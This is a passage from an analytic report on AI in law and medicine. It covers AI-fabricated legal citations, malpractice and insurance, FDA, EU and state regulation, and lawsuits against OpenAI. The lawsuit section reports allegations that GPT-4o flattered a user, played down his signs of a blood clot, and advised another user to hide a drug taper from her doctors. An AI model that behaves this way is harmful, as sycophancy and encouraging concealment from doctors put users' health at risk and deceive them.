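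Rollo knew the risks of AI, so the error probably came from splitting the work rather than from ignorance. The person who drafted the argument knew what each case had to prove, while the people checking the citations may have confirmed only that the cases existed. A lawyer may also expect a junior to catch any problem, and the junior may assume that a senior lawyer has read the cases.

Other lawyers still misunderstand the tools. In September the New Mexico Supreme Court fined Stephen Aarons $5,000 and held him in contempt over a brief in a murder appeal. He had given ChatGPT a transcript and other case materials and expected "a bulletproof summary," Reuters reported in *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a story that The Jerusalem Post carried. The summary included testimony from witnesses who did not exist.

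### What citation checkers catch

Software can look up every citation in a database and flag any that are missing, which catches the kind of error made in *Mata*. It can also compare a quotation with the text of the opinion, and a citator can show that a later court has overruled the case. Charlotin sells or demonstrates his own checker, PelAIkan, which he developed from his database.

The cases in Rollo's brief were real, so a lookup would not have flagged them. Checking the quotations would have flagged the first version but not the correction, which no longer had quotation marks. To find the remaining errors, someone had to read the opinions and compare them with the argument. A language model can attempt this, but it may misread the opinions as the first model did, so its approval is weaker evidence than a failed lookup. None of these checks would have caught the false testimony in Aarons's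 brief, because case-law databases don't include the trial record.

Lawyers who use AI products built for legal work still need to check the output. Most of the database's entries for American lawyers don't identify the tool. Of the 117 that do, about 57 name ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name products sold to lawyers.

### When checking saves time

Let W be the time it takes to write an answer from scratch, C the time to check an AI draft, p the chance that the draft is flawed, and F the time to repair a flawed one. Using the draft saves time if

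$$C + pF < W$$

Suppose a legal memo takes four hours to write. A lawyer who finds a flaw throws the draft away and starts again, so F is also four hours. The table shows the average total time per memo. The 46% row matches Astra for Law's result in the launch test, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Share of drafts with a flaw | 30-minute check | 90-minute check | 3-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
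| 5% | 0.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 20% | 1.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 46% | 2.3 hours | 3.3 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 80% | 3.7 hours | 4.7 hours | 6.2 hours |

At a 46% error rate, the draft saves time if checking it takes less than about two hours and ten minutes. Many flaws are quicker to fix than this example assumes. If a repair takes one hour, the total is about 3.5 hours even with the three-hour check.

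The table assumes that the lawyer finds every flaw. If 46% of drafts are flawed and she misses one in ten of those, about 5 memos in 100 still go out with a mistake. Hard cases are the most worrying because, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify.

Lawyers also have less reason to check a tool's work as the tool improves. Suppose a lawyer who files a flawed brief loses an average of 100 hours to corrections, hearings and lost business. A 90-minute check that catches every flaw saves her time on average only if more than 1.5% of drafts are flawed. Below that rate, a lawyer who considers only her own time would skip the check, even though her client might lose a case. Rules and sanctions give her a reason to take the client's loss into account.

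There is less evidence on time in medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In Nairobi, AI Consult did not change the median consultation length. It interrupted officers only over serious concerns, so they did not have to read and check a full answer for every patient.

### Malpractice

A patient or client who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the professional fell below the standard of care and that this caused a loss. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor or lawyer would have done in the same situation. Relying on an AI's answer is no defense if a competent colleague would have checked it.

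A doctor who follows AI advice that agrees with accepted practice therefore faces fairly little legal risk, even if the patient does badly. The risk is greater if the doctor follows unusual advice without a good reason. That may make doctors cautious about AI advice that departs from normal practice, even in the occasional case where it is right.

Proving a loss is often the harder part in law, because a client usually has to show that the case would have ended better with competent work. Rollo's clients won, so they would struggle to claim damages for the brief, even though the court sanctioned him. A client can also lose a case for reasons unrelated to an AI error.

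A professional who refuses to use AI might be found negligent even if few colleagues use it, because following custom does not always protect a defendant. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Most tugs then had no radios. Courts usually defer more to custom in medicine, but there are rare exceptions. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's highest court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test.

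The evidence from Penda is too weak to support such a claim against a doctor today. The tool improved records, but the trial did not show that patients recovered more often. The claim would be stronger if a later trial found fewer deaths or if most clinics adopted such tools.

A clinic that already uses such a tool faces a more immediate risk. AI Consult logs its warnings, and a jury could learn from a similar log in an American clinic that a doctor dismissed a correct red warning minutes before sending a patient home. The doctor may have had a good reason, but would need to explain it. Such logs could also lead doctors to follow warnings they think are wrong.

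### Contracts, sanctions and insurance

A professional who pays for an AI error will probably recover little from OpenAI. OpenAI's 2025 standard agreement for business customers makes the customer responsible for evaluating output and generally limits OpenAI's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The agreement also excludes most indirect losses, such as lost profits. If a firm pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and an AI error in a contract costs the firm's client $5 million, the firm could recover at most $200,000 under that limit, and only if it proved that OpenAI had broken the agreement. Large firms may negotiate better terms.

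OpenAI promises to defend business customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property. This indemnity would help a firm whose AI-written text allegedly copies a book, but it does not cover claims over an invented precedent or a missed diagnosis.

Courts have begun ordering lawyers who file fake citations to pay the opponents who find them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. In October a New York lawyer was ordered to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations, after the judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). These sums are much larger than the typical fine and give opponents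 a reason to look for errors.

Malpractice insurance may pay a client's claim, but lawyers' policies commonly exclude fines and sanctions. Whether a policy covers an AI error depends on its wording. Many older policies don't mention AI but cover "professional services", a term that arguably includes a brief that a lawyer drafted with ChatGPT and signed.

Insurers have started to write exclusions for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. That insurance covers risks such as injuries on a company's premises, while malpractice policies usually cover professional mistakes, so these exclusions matter more to businesses that offer customers a chatbot than to doctors or lawyers. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, for claims arising from any actual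 or alleged use of AI. It is meant for several kinds of policy, including errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. If a law firm's policy included that wording, the insurer could refuse a claim over a bad brief prepared with AI, even if the main cause was a lawyer's failure to check it.

An injured client then depends on what the firm itself can pay. Someone harmed by advice from consumer ChatGPT has no doctor or lawyer to sue for malpractice and would have to bring any claim against OpenAI.

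## Which regulators and licensing laws apply

An American doctor needs a state license, and the maker of a new heart monitor needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. ChatGPT does some of what a doctor and a heart monitor do, but no state has licensed it and the FDA has not cleared it.

### When software is a medical device

US law defines a medical device as a product "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions," or in treating or preventing disease. The definition depends on intended purpose, so a camera is a medical device if its maker sells it for finding skin cancer but not if its maker sells it for vacation photos.

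In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software must meet four conditions to qualify:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as a lab report or a clinical guideline.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional.
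- It lets the professional review the basis for them, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The exemption relies on a trained person to catch the software's mistakes. Patients usually can't, and the FDA states that software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. ChatGPT for Clinicians could therefore qualify for the exemption, while Health in ChatGPT, giving a patient the same recommendation, might not.

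On January 6, 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software and its guidance on wellness products. It did not ask for public comment, and *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls that unusual for changes of this size. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the revisions as a way to promote AI. Under the main change to the decision-support guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against a tool that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. The FDA did not relax the rule on advice to patients.

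The second document, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers products for fitness, sleep, stress and similar purposes. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is excluded by law from the definition of a device. Software that links lifestyle to a chronic disease may be a device, but the FDA does not enforce its device rules against it as long as the risk is low, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. The FDA can change that enforcement policy itself, but only Congress can change the exclusion.

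The new wellness policy loosens the rules for wearables. In 2025 the FDA sent the fitness-band maker WHOOP a warning letter for selling an unauthorized device. Now a band may estimate blood pressure as a wellness feature if it meets certain conditions. But a product falls outside the policy if it refers to specific diseases or offers treatment guidance. It may suggest seeing a professional, as long as it does not name a condition. Within these limits, ChatGPT could plan a workout but not discuss a patient's high cholesterol and statin.

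### Three answers under the FDA's rules

The FDA looks at each function of a product separately, so one chatbot can fall into several categories in a single conversation.

| What ChatGPT does | How the FDA treats similar software | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what "LDL" means | Not a device | Interpreting the user's own result and recommending what to do |
| Tells a user to go to the emergency room | May be a device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules | Basing the advice on heart signals from a watch |
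| Calculates a patient's insulin dose | A device | Only repeating the dose on a drug's label |

The first answer is easy to classify, because the FDA lists medical definitions among the functions that are not devices.

The second is on another FDA list, of functions the agency chooses not to police. That list includes software that asks users about their symptoms and recommends a type of health care facility. The FDA had fixed questionnaires in mind, and it is unclear whether an open-ended conversation that draws on ten years of medical records still fits. If it does, the FDA has chosen not to police the function that the Mount Sinai researchers tested. The FDA does intend to regulate, as a device, software that monitors signals from a wearable for a heart attack.

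Software that calculates drug doses is the clearest case for regulation. The FDA gives the example of a device that works out a diabetic patient's insulin dose from meals, blood sugar and planned exercise. It does not qualify for the exemption because its user is a patient and the decision is urgent. ChatGPT can do the same arithmetic if someone types in the numbers, although OpenAI does not sell it for that purpose.

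### Does OpenAI's disclaimer settle the matter?

OpenAI said in January that ChatGPT Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." Two Harvard-affiliated students, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that this statement does not keep the product from being a medical device. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from any relevant source, including its design and what the company knows about its customers. Martin and Peile say that people will obviously ask about a persistent cough or a strange mole, and that OpenAI built nothing to stop them.

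If knowing how people use a product is enough, that argument would also apply to Google, which knows that people search for their symptoms. A stronger argument is that OpenAI can hardly call a use accidental when it advertises the ability behind it, such as a model's improved ability to recognize when someone may need urgent care.

Martin and Peile also think the FDA should be required to act, but American courts are unlikely to force it to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

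### What the FDA has said about chatbots

The FDA has shown little interest in regulating ChatGPT. In January, Commissioner Makary told Fox Business that if something simply provides information, "like ChatGPT or Google, we're not going to outrun that lion," according to Stieber's *FDA Says Many Fitness Wearables, AI Tools Exempt From Regulation*. His remark is hard to reconcile with the guidance he had just issued, because a chatbot that tells a patient what to do is making a recommendation as well as providing information. He was stating priorities in an interview, and a later commissioner is free to depart from them.

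MedTech Dive reported that by September the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI, which writes text or makes images. It also reported that commercial chatbots are currently outside the agency's purview. That describes the FDA's practice, and no court has ruled on whether the law would allow it to do more.

On August 18 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It proposes to judge risk on two scales: how far the software goes, from giving information to acting on its own, and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. An insulin dose would rank high on the second scale and a definition low on both. But the paper does not say which functions are devices in the first place, which is the most important question for OpenAI. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion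 Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out this gap and warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter (2026), *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the companies that make generative AI medical devices to be responsible for their safety, arguing that the makers are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya (2026), *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That would reverse the usual terms of OpenAI's business contracts.

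### Europe and the United Kingdom

OpenAI gave no reason in its January announcement for leaving out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Ordinary ChatGPT is available there, so a patient in Paris can still paste in a lab report and ask what it means.

Whether software is a medical device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation also depends on its intended purpose, which the regulation defines by what the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and promotional material. OpenAI's disclaimer would probably matter more there than in the United States, unless its advertising contradicted it. But the EU is stricter about professional tools, because it has no equivalent of the American exemption for them. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU's highest court held that software which checks a doctor's prescriptions against a patient's data, to detect drug interactions and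 excessive doses, can be a medical device.

If Health in ChatGPT counted as a medical device in the EU, its class would depend on the harm a wrong answer could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, and an independent body must assess it before sale. If a bad decision could cause death, the software can fall into class III, the strictest class. Software that advises people on whether to go to the emergency room could plausibly be in class III. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed easing these rules so that more software would fall into lower classes.

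Under the EU's AI Act, an AI product that needs independent assessment as a medical device is also "high-risk", so its maker must manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed these duties for such products until August 2, 2028. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, with duties from December 2, 2027. This arguably covers a chatbot that sends people to the hospital, though the wording better fits systems used by emergency services. In law, the high-risk list includes AI that helps judges interpret the law but not chatbots that advise litigants.

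Britain has no AI Act. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model adapted for or directed at medical purposes probably is one. On that approach, ordinary ChatGPT would avoid regulation as a medical device, but a health service that reads medical records would find it much harder to do so.

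### Practicing without a license

Device law governs products, while licensing law governs who may do certain work. In the United States, licensing law is mainly state law. New York defines the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease, pain, injury, deformity or physical condition, and makes it a crime to practice without a license.

States define the practice of law less precisely. It usually includes representing someone else in court, drafting legal documents for others and applying the law to another person's situation. People may always represent themselves. The rules were looser in the early United States. In 1842, New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practice law (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). States that restricted practice wanted to protect clients from incompetent representatives.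 Later, as corporations competed with lawyers for legal work, the restrictions came to protect lawyers' business as well.

Anyone may give general information about medicine or law. In *New York County Lawyers' Association v. Dacey* (1967), New York's highest court let a non-lawyer publish a book of forms and instructions for avoiding probate because he was addressing the public, not advising a particular client. Telling readers that Californians have 10 court days to answer an eviction suit is information, but telling a tenant to file an answer that raises her broken heating as a defense looks like advice because it requires judgment about her case. If that judgment is bad, she can lose the apartment, and she may have no way to recognize the mistake.

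Software has made this line hard to draw for decades. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that filled in legal forms, amounted to the practice of law. Within months the Texas legislature exempted such software if it clearly stated that it was not a substitute for a lawyer. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court ruled against the seller of a bankruptcy program that selected legal exemptions for its users. Unlike a blank form, which resembles Dacey's book, a program that selects the answers does part of a lawyer's job.

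ChatGPT goes well beyond those programs. It responds to one person's facts, as a lawyer does, but the law was written to stop people and firms from practicing without a license. A court could treat OpenAI as practicing law, although no one at OpenAI reads the question. It could also treat ChatGPT as a tool for doing one's own legal work, which the law allows. In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), a federal appeals court suggested that a person doing tasks a machine could perform entirely was not practicing law. If courts applied that reasoning to today's models, little work would be reserved for licensed lawyers.

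### The free-speech objection

Legal and medical advice is speech, which the US Constitution protects. The Supreme Court held in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) that speech by professionals is not a separate category with weaker protection. It went further in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), siding with a counselor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as applied to talk therapy. A state that forbids a chatbot from telling a tenant about her legal defenses restricts what she may hear, and without the chatbot she would often get no advice.

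Courts have not accepted this argument for every kind of advice. The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train non-lawyers to help New Yorkers answer debt-collection suits. A federal judge blocked the state from enforcing its licensing law against the program, but an appeals court overturned that order in September 2025. It held that the law did not target speech for its content and that courts should apply a less demanding test. That reasoning may be harder to defend after *Chiles*.

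States can still punish malpractice that consists only of speech, and they can forbid false claims of holding a license. The free-speech objection is therefore strongest against a ban on giving advice and weakest against liability for careless advice or rules about professional titles. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot's output counts as anyone's speech.

### New state laws

California has the narrowest law. AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids AI developers and deployers from using terms, in advertising or in the product, that imply a licensed human is providing the AI's health advice. Licensing boards can enforce it, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The law would prohibit a chatbot from introducing itself as a doctor, but not from giving dangerous advice without claiming a license.

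Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, bars anyone from offering or providing therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist would. Penalties run up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so a company that sells an "AI therapist" is clearly covered. It is less clear whether a long conversation with ordinary ChatGPT about someone's depression counts as "providing" therapy.

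New York's Senate Bill 7263 would go further by barring the owner of a chatbot from letting it give any substantive response, information or advice that would be unlicensed practice of medicine, law or another licensed profession if a person gave it. Users could sue for their losses, and the owner could not avoid liability by notifying them that they were talking to a machine. A Senate committee approved the bill in early 2026, and it will lapse at the end of the year unless it becomes law. The bill would settle whether software can break the rules against unlicensed practice, but courts would still have to decide which responses count as advice rather than information. Given that uncertainty, a cautious company might refuse to discuss an eviction notice in any detail.

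Martin and Peile count more than 200 state AI statutes in 48 states, many taking effect in 2026. They find that these statutes are mostly limited to transparency, consumer protection and child safety.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The order cannot itself repeal a state law. A court would have to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or Congress would have to override it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. General rules on unlicensed practice are less exposed to these challenges than AB 489 or the Illinois act, because they apply to everyone and don't single out any technology.

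### The FTC's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims without deciding whether a product is a medical device or its advice counts as practicing law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency was asking for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

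None of those reported topics is specific to health claims, but questions about privacy policies could easily cover OpenAI's changing promises about medical records, and questions about safeguards could cover its crisis alerts. A subpoena is a demand for information, not a finding of wrongdoing.

The FTC's earlier case against DoNotPay shows how the agency might treat claims about professional quality. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer," and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. In a settlement finalized in 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. OpenAI is in a better position because it has published a great deal of test data, but the FTC could still ask whether scores on questions from clinicians support what OpenAI tells patients.

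### Proposals for reform

The most direct proposal is to require FDA clearance for health chatbots. Mount Sinai's researchers found the asthma failures with a few dozen written cases, and OpenAI or a regulator could have run the same test before launch. The main difficulty is that OpenAI replaces its models every few months. If each replacement needed a full review, patients might be left with an older and worse model. The FDA already approves certain kinds of device updates in advance. Doing the same for chatbots would help, though a new model can change every answer at once.

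Clearance could also miss most users, because early users had most of their health conversations outside the dedicated health space. A rule covering only products marketed for health would push companies to remove the health label without changing how their chatbots behave. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. This would close the gap, but it would bring almost every general-purpose assistant under some form of health regulation.

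Opponents of clearance stress cost and choice. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) cites an estimate that AI could save $200 to $360 billion a year in American health care. That estimate covers AI adoption across health care, so it is weak evidence of what reviewing chatbots would cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues more carefully that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay useful tools or discourage investment.

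A second idea is to license AI much as states license doctors. The FDA's discussion paper describes a similar approach, a "competency-based" assessment that would combine benchmarks with confirmation in clinical settings. This suits software that people can ask anything, since no one can test every question. A regulator could also permit only some tasks. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state authorized it and the FDA had cleared it.

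Much depends on the standard for passing. The FDA is considering a comparison with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The model that free users got in August, which roughly matched physicians on HealthBench Professional, might pass a test against the median clinician and fail one against the panel. The Oxford experiment also showed that exams are poor predictors of what happens with patients, so the clinical part of the assessment would have to include laypeople using the chatbot. Doctors can lose their careers if they harm a patient, and because a model faces no such risk, a license for AI would need to put that pressure on the company.

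Lawyers have questioned whether the FDA has authority over devices that do a doctor's work (Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*). The agency says its paper does not address whether it would need new legal powers.

Regulated trial zones, often called sandboxes, let companies operate under supervision before they meet all the usual rules. The FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts participants from premarket authorization while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. Utah announced in January 2026 that it would let the company Doctronic use AI to renew some prescriptions, with doctors checking the first 250 in each class of drugs. Such trials could show what patients do with the advice and how they fare, which is the most obvious gap in the evidence. But a pilot with a few thousand closely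 watched patients can miss a rare harm, and it does not cover the hundreds of millions of people who already use ChatGPT. Patients also need to know that they are in a trial, because they take on risk before anyone knows how large it is.

Mandatory audits could cover both medicine and law, and would not depend on whether a chatbot is a device or is practicing a profession. An auditor could retest each new model and demand figures that OpenAI leaves out, such as the starting rate behind its reported fall in flagged health errors. But auditing real conversations means letting more people read them, and an audit based on weak rubrics would miss wrong doses just as HealthBench does. An audit law would also fail, as New York City's did, if each company could decide whether its product gives medical or legal advice. The city began requiring bias audits of hiring software in 2023 but left employers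 wide discretion to decide whether the rule applied to them. Researchers who then checked 391 employers found published audits from only 18.

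## Lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice

Scott Winters, a former pastor who lives in Florida, says ChatGPT talked him out of seeing a doctor for weeks before blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. His lawsuit is one of at least four that people or their families filed against OpenAI in 2026 over health advice. The descriptions below of the conversations and the harm are the plaintiffs' allegations. Public reports up to early December show no ruling on any of their claims.

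### Scott Winters and GPT-4o

Winters, 55, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 22, 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He started using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, in June 2024. At first he asked about subjects such as geography and the Bible.

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's answers to his health questions changed. When he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025 it was giving him a morning, midday and evening dosing schedule for two supplements. His lawyers include a graph of his chats and say the advice to see a professional faded as he used ChatGPT more.

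On June 4, 2025, Winters had a dizzy spell at home. Four days later another one forced him to stop mid-sermon. Emergency workers examined him and said his condition appeared stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and drew up a recovery plan that kept him in a recliner. It told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend."

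On June 10 he was too dizzy to stand and crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photo of the floor between him and the recliner, and it explained how to scoot back but did not tell him to get help. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave."

In July, Winters told ChatGPT that his groin was tender. ChatGPT replied that this was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut and pelvic problems and "not something dangerous." Hours later, on the morning of July 13, he called 911. Doctors found a massive pulmonary embolism (clots blocking the arteries of the lungs) and concluded that it had developed because he had moved so little. Winters survived but says he lost his career, his ministry and his home.

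He brings eight claims. In four, he accuses OpenAI of defective design and inadequate warnings, alleging each as both negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. In a fifth, he claims OpenAI was negligent because it practiced medicine without a license. The other three allege unfair business practices, an invasion of privacy, and a personal failure by Altman. Winters says Altman cut GPT-4o's safety testing short to launch the model before a competitor's.

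Besides damages, Winters wants the court to order OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o, to end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help, and to refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment. He also wants ChatGPT Health halted until independent auditors find it safe. That last order will be hard to get, because the product launched six months after his embolism and he doesn't claim to have used it. A rule against answering questions about diagnosis would also affect everyone else who asks ChatGPT about their health.

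OpenAI responded that ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care." It added that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions" oversimplifies the issue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. Dupré's *Not a Doctor* reports that OpenAI also told Futurism that current safeguards guide users toward real-world help.

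### An epilepsy drug, a mental health crisis and an overdose

Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI in a California state court on October 27. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that Wan cut her daily dose of the drug, lamotrigine, from 400 milligrams to zero, and that her parents are bringing product-liability claims.

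They also allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide the change from her doctors (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). If the chats confirm this, that advice may be more damaging to OpenAI than the schedule, because her doctors were the most likely to catch the mistake.

In another suit, from autumn 2026, a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health problems, and that the advice led to a crisis (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). His injury may be harder to prove than Winters's lung clots, which showed on a scan, because a scan cannot show whether bad advice or an existing illness caused a mental health crisis.

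The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old California student, sued OpenAI on May 12, 2026. They allege that GPT-4o recommended the drug combination that killed him a year earlier and that OpenAI deliberately removed safety measures to keep users engaged (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). If ChatGPT no longer uses GPT-4o, destroying the model would do little to protect current users.

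### Negligence

To win on negligence, Winters has to prove that OpenAI owed him a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused his injury. A company that sells a product to the public generally has to protect its users from foreseeable physical harm, so the dispute is likely to be about the last two points.

The reply about his groin is probably his best evidence that something went wrong. Tenderness there after weeks of sitting is a well-known warning sign of a clot in a deep vein, and ChatGPT had both facts. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that OpenAI was careless, since even a carefully tested model makes mistakes. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because the host had no evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than a reasonable developer.

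Winters points to the shortened testing and to OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous." The admission concerned an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew within days, more than a month before the June conversations. The update therefore doesn't explain what ChatGPT told him in June, but the admission shows that OpenAI knew by then how agreeable the model could become.

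### Design defect

Under strict liability Winters doesn't have to show that OpenAI was careless. California has used two tests for a defective design since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff can win on either:

- The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
- The design's risks outweighed its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater.

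Courts apply the consumer test only to products that people understand well enough from everyday use to know how safe they should be. Many people use ChatGPT every day but have no clear idea how often its medical answers are wrong. Winters's lawyers also describe the wrong expectation, that a chatbot will not encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions." They seem to have carried this over from a different kind of case and can correct it.

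The risk-benefit test suits him better because he objects to particular features of ChatGPT, namely its memory, human-sounding sympathy, flattery and repeated offers to continue. OpenAI can point to the people who get useful health information from ChatGPT, but they would still get it from a version that flattered them less. It is fairer to compare GPT-4o with and without these features.

His proposed alternative is weaker. He argues that OpenAI could have ended the conversation automatically, as he says it does when users ask for copyrighted song lyrics. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, made a similar argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). But a request for lyrics is obvious from one message, while a medical conversation may become dangerous only over weeks. Ending the conversation with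 a man who is lying on the floor could also leave him worse off. Telling him to call a doctor would have been safer, and GPT-4o had given such advice in October 2024.

### Failure to warn

Winters also has to show that OpenAI knew or could have known of a danger, that ordinary users would not have recognized it, and that an adequate warning would have changed what happened. He says the only label read "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." That label doesn't distinguish a wrong diagnosis from a trivial error, and it doesn't mention the risk of putting off care.

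OpenAI can argue that a better label would have made no difference. Winters stayed away from the hospital even though people at his church urged him to go, so he might have ignored a line of small print too. He would reply that he trusted ChatGPT more than them. A specific warning in the conversation, when he mentioned his groin, might have persuaded him to go even though other people's advice had not.

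### Unlicensed practice as a civil claim

California makes it a crime to practice medicine without a license. Winters relies on this law and a rule of evidence that presumes a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury and protect people like the victim. If the presumption applies, OpenAI would have to prove that it acted with due care.

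He also invokes AB 489, a California law that bans AI from implying that its health advice comes from a licensed human. The law took effect more than five months after his embolism, so it is hard to see how a violation by OpenAI could have caused his injury.

Only the general licensing law remains, and it is unsettled whether software can violate it. Even if it can, a violation may not be enough to prove negligence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralyzed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no license to practice medicine. New York's highest court held that the missing license did not by itself prove negligence, because injuries result from a lack of skill rather than the lack of a license. New York later changed that rule by statute, and the decision doesn't bind California courts, but OpenAI could still argue that a license would not have made GPT-4o's answers any better.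 Winters would then have to show that the advice fell below the standard of a competent doctor, which is much of what he hoped the presumption would spare him from proving.

### Is an answer a product?

Strict liability applies to products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

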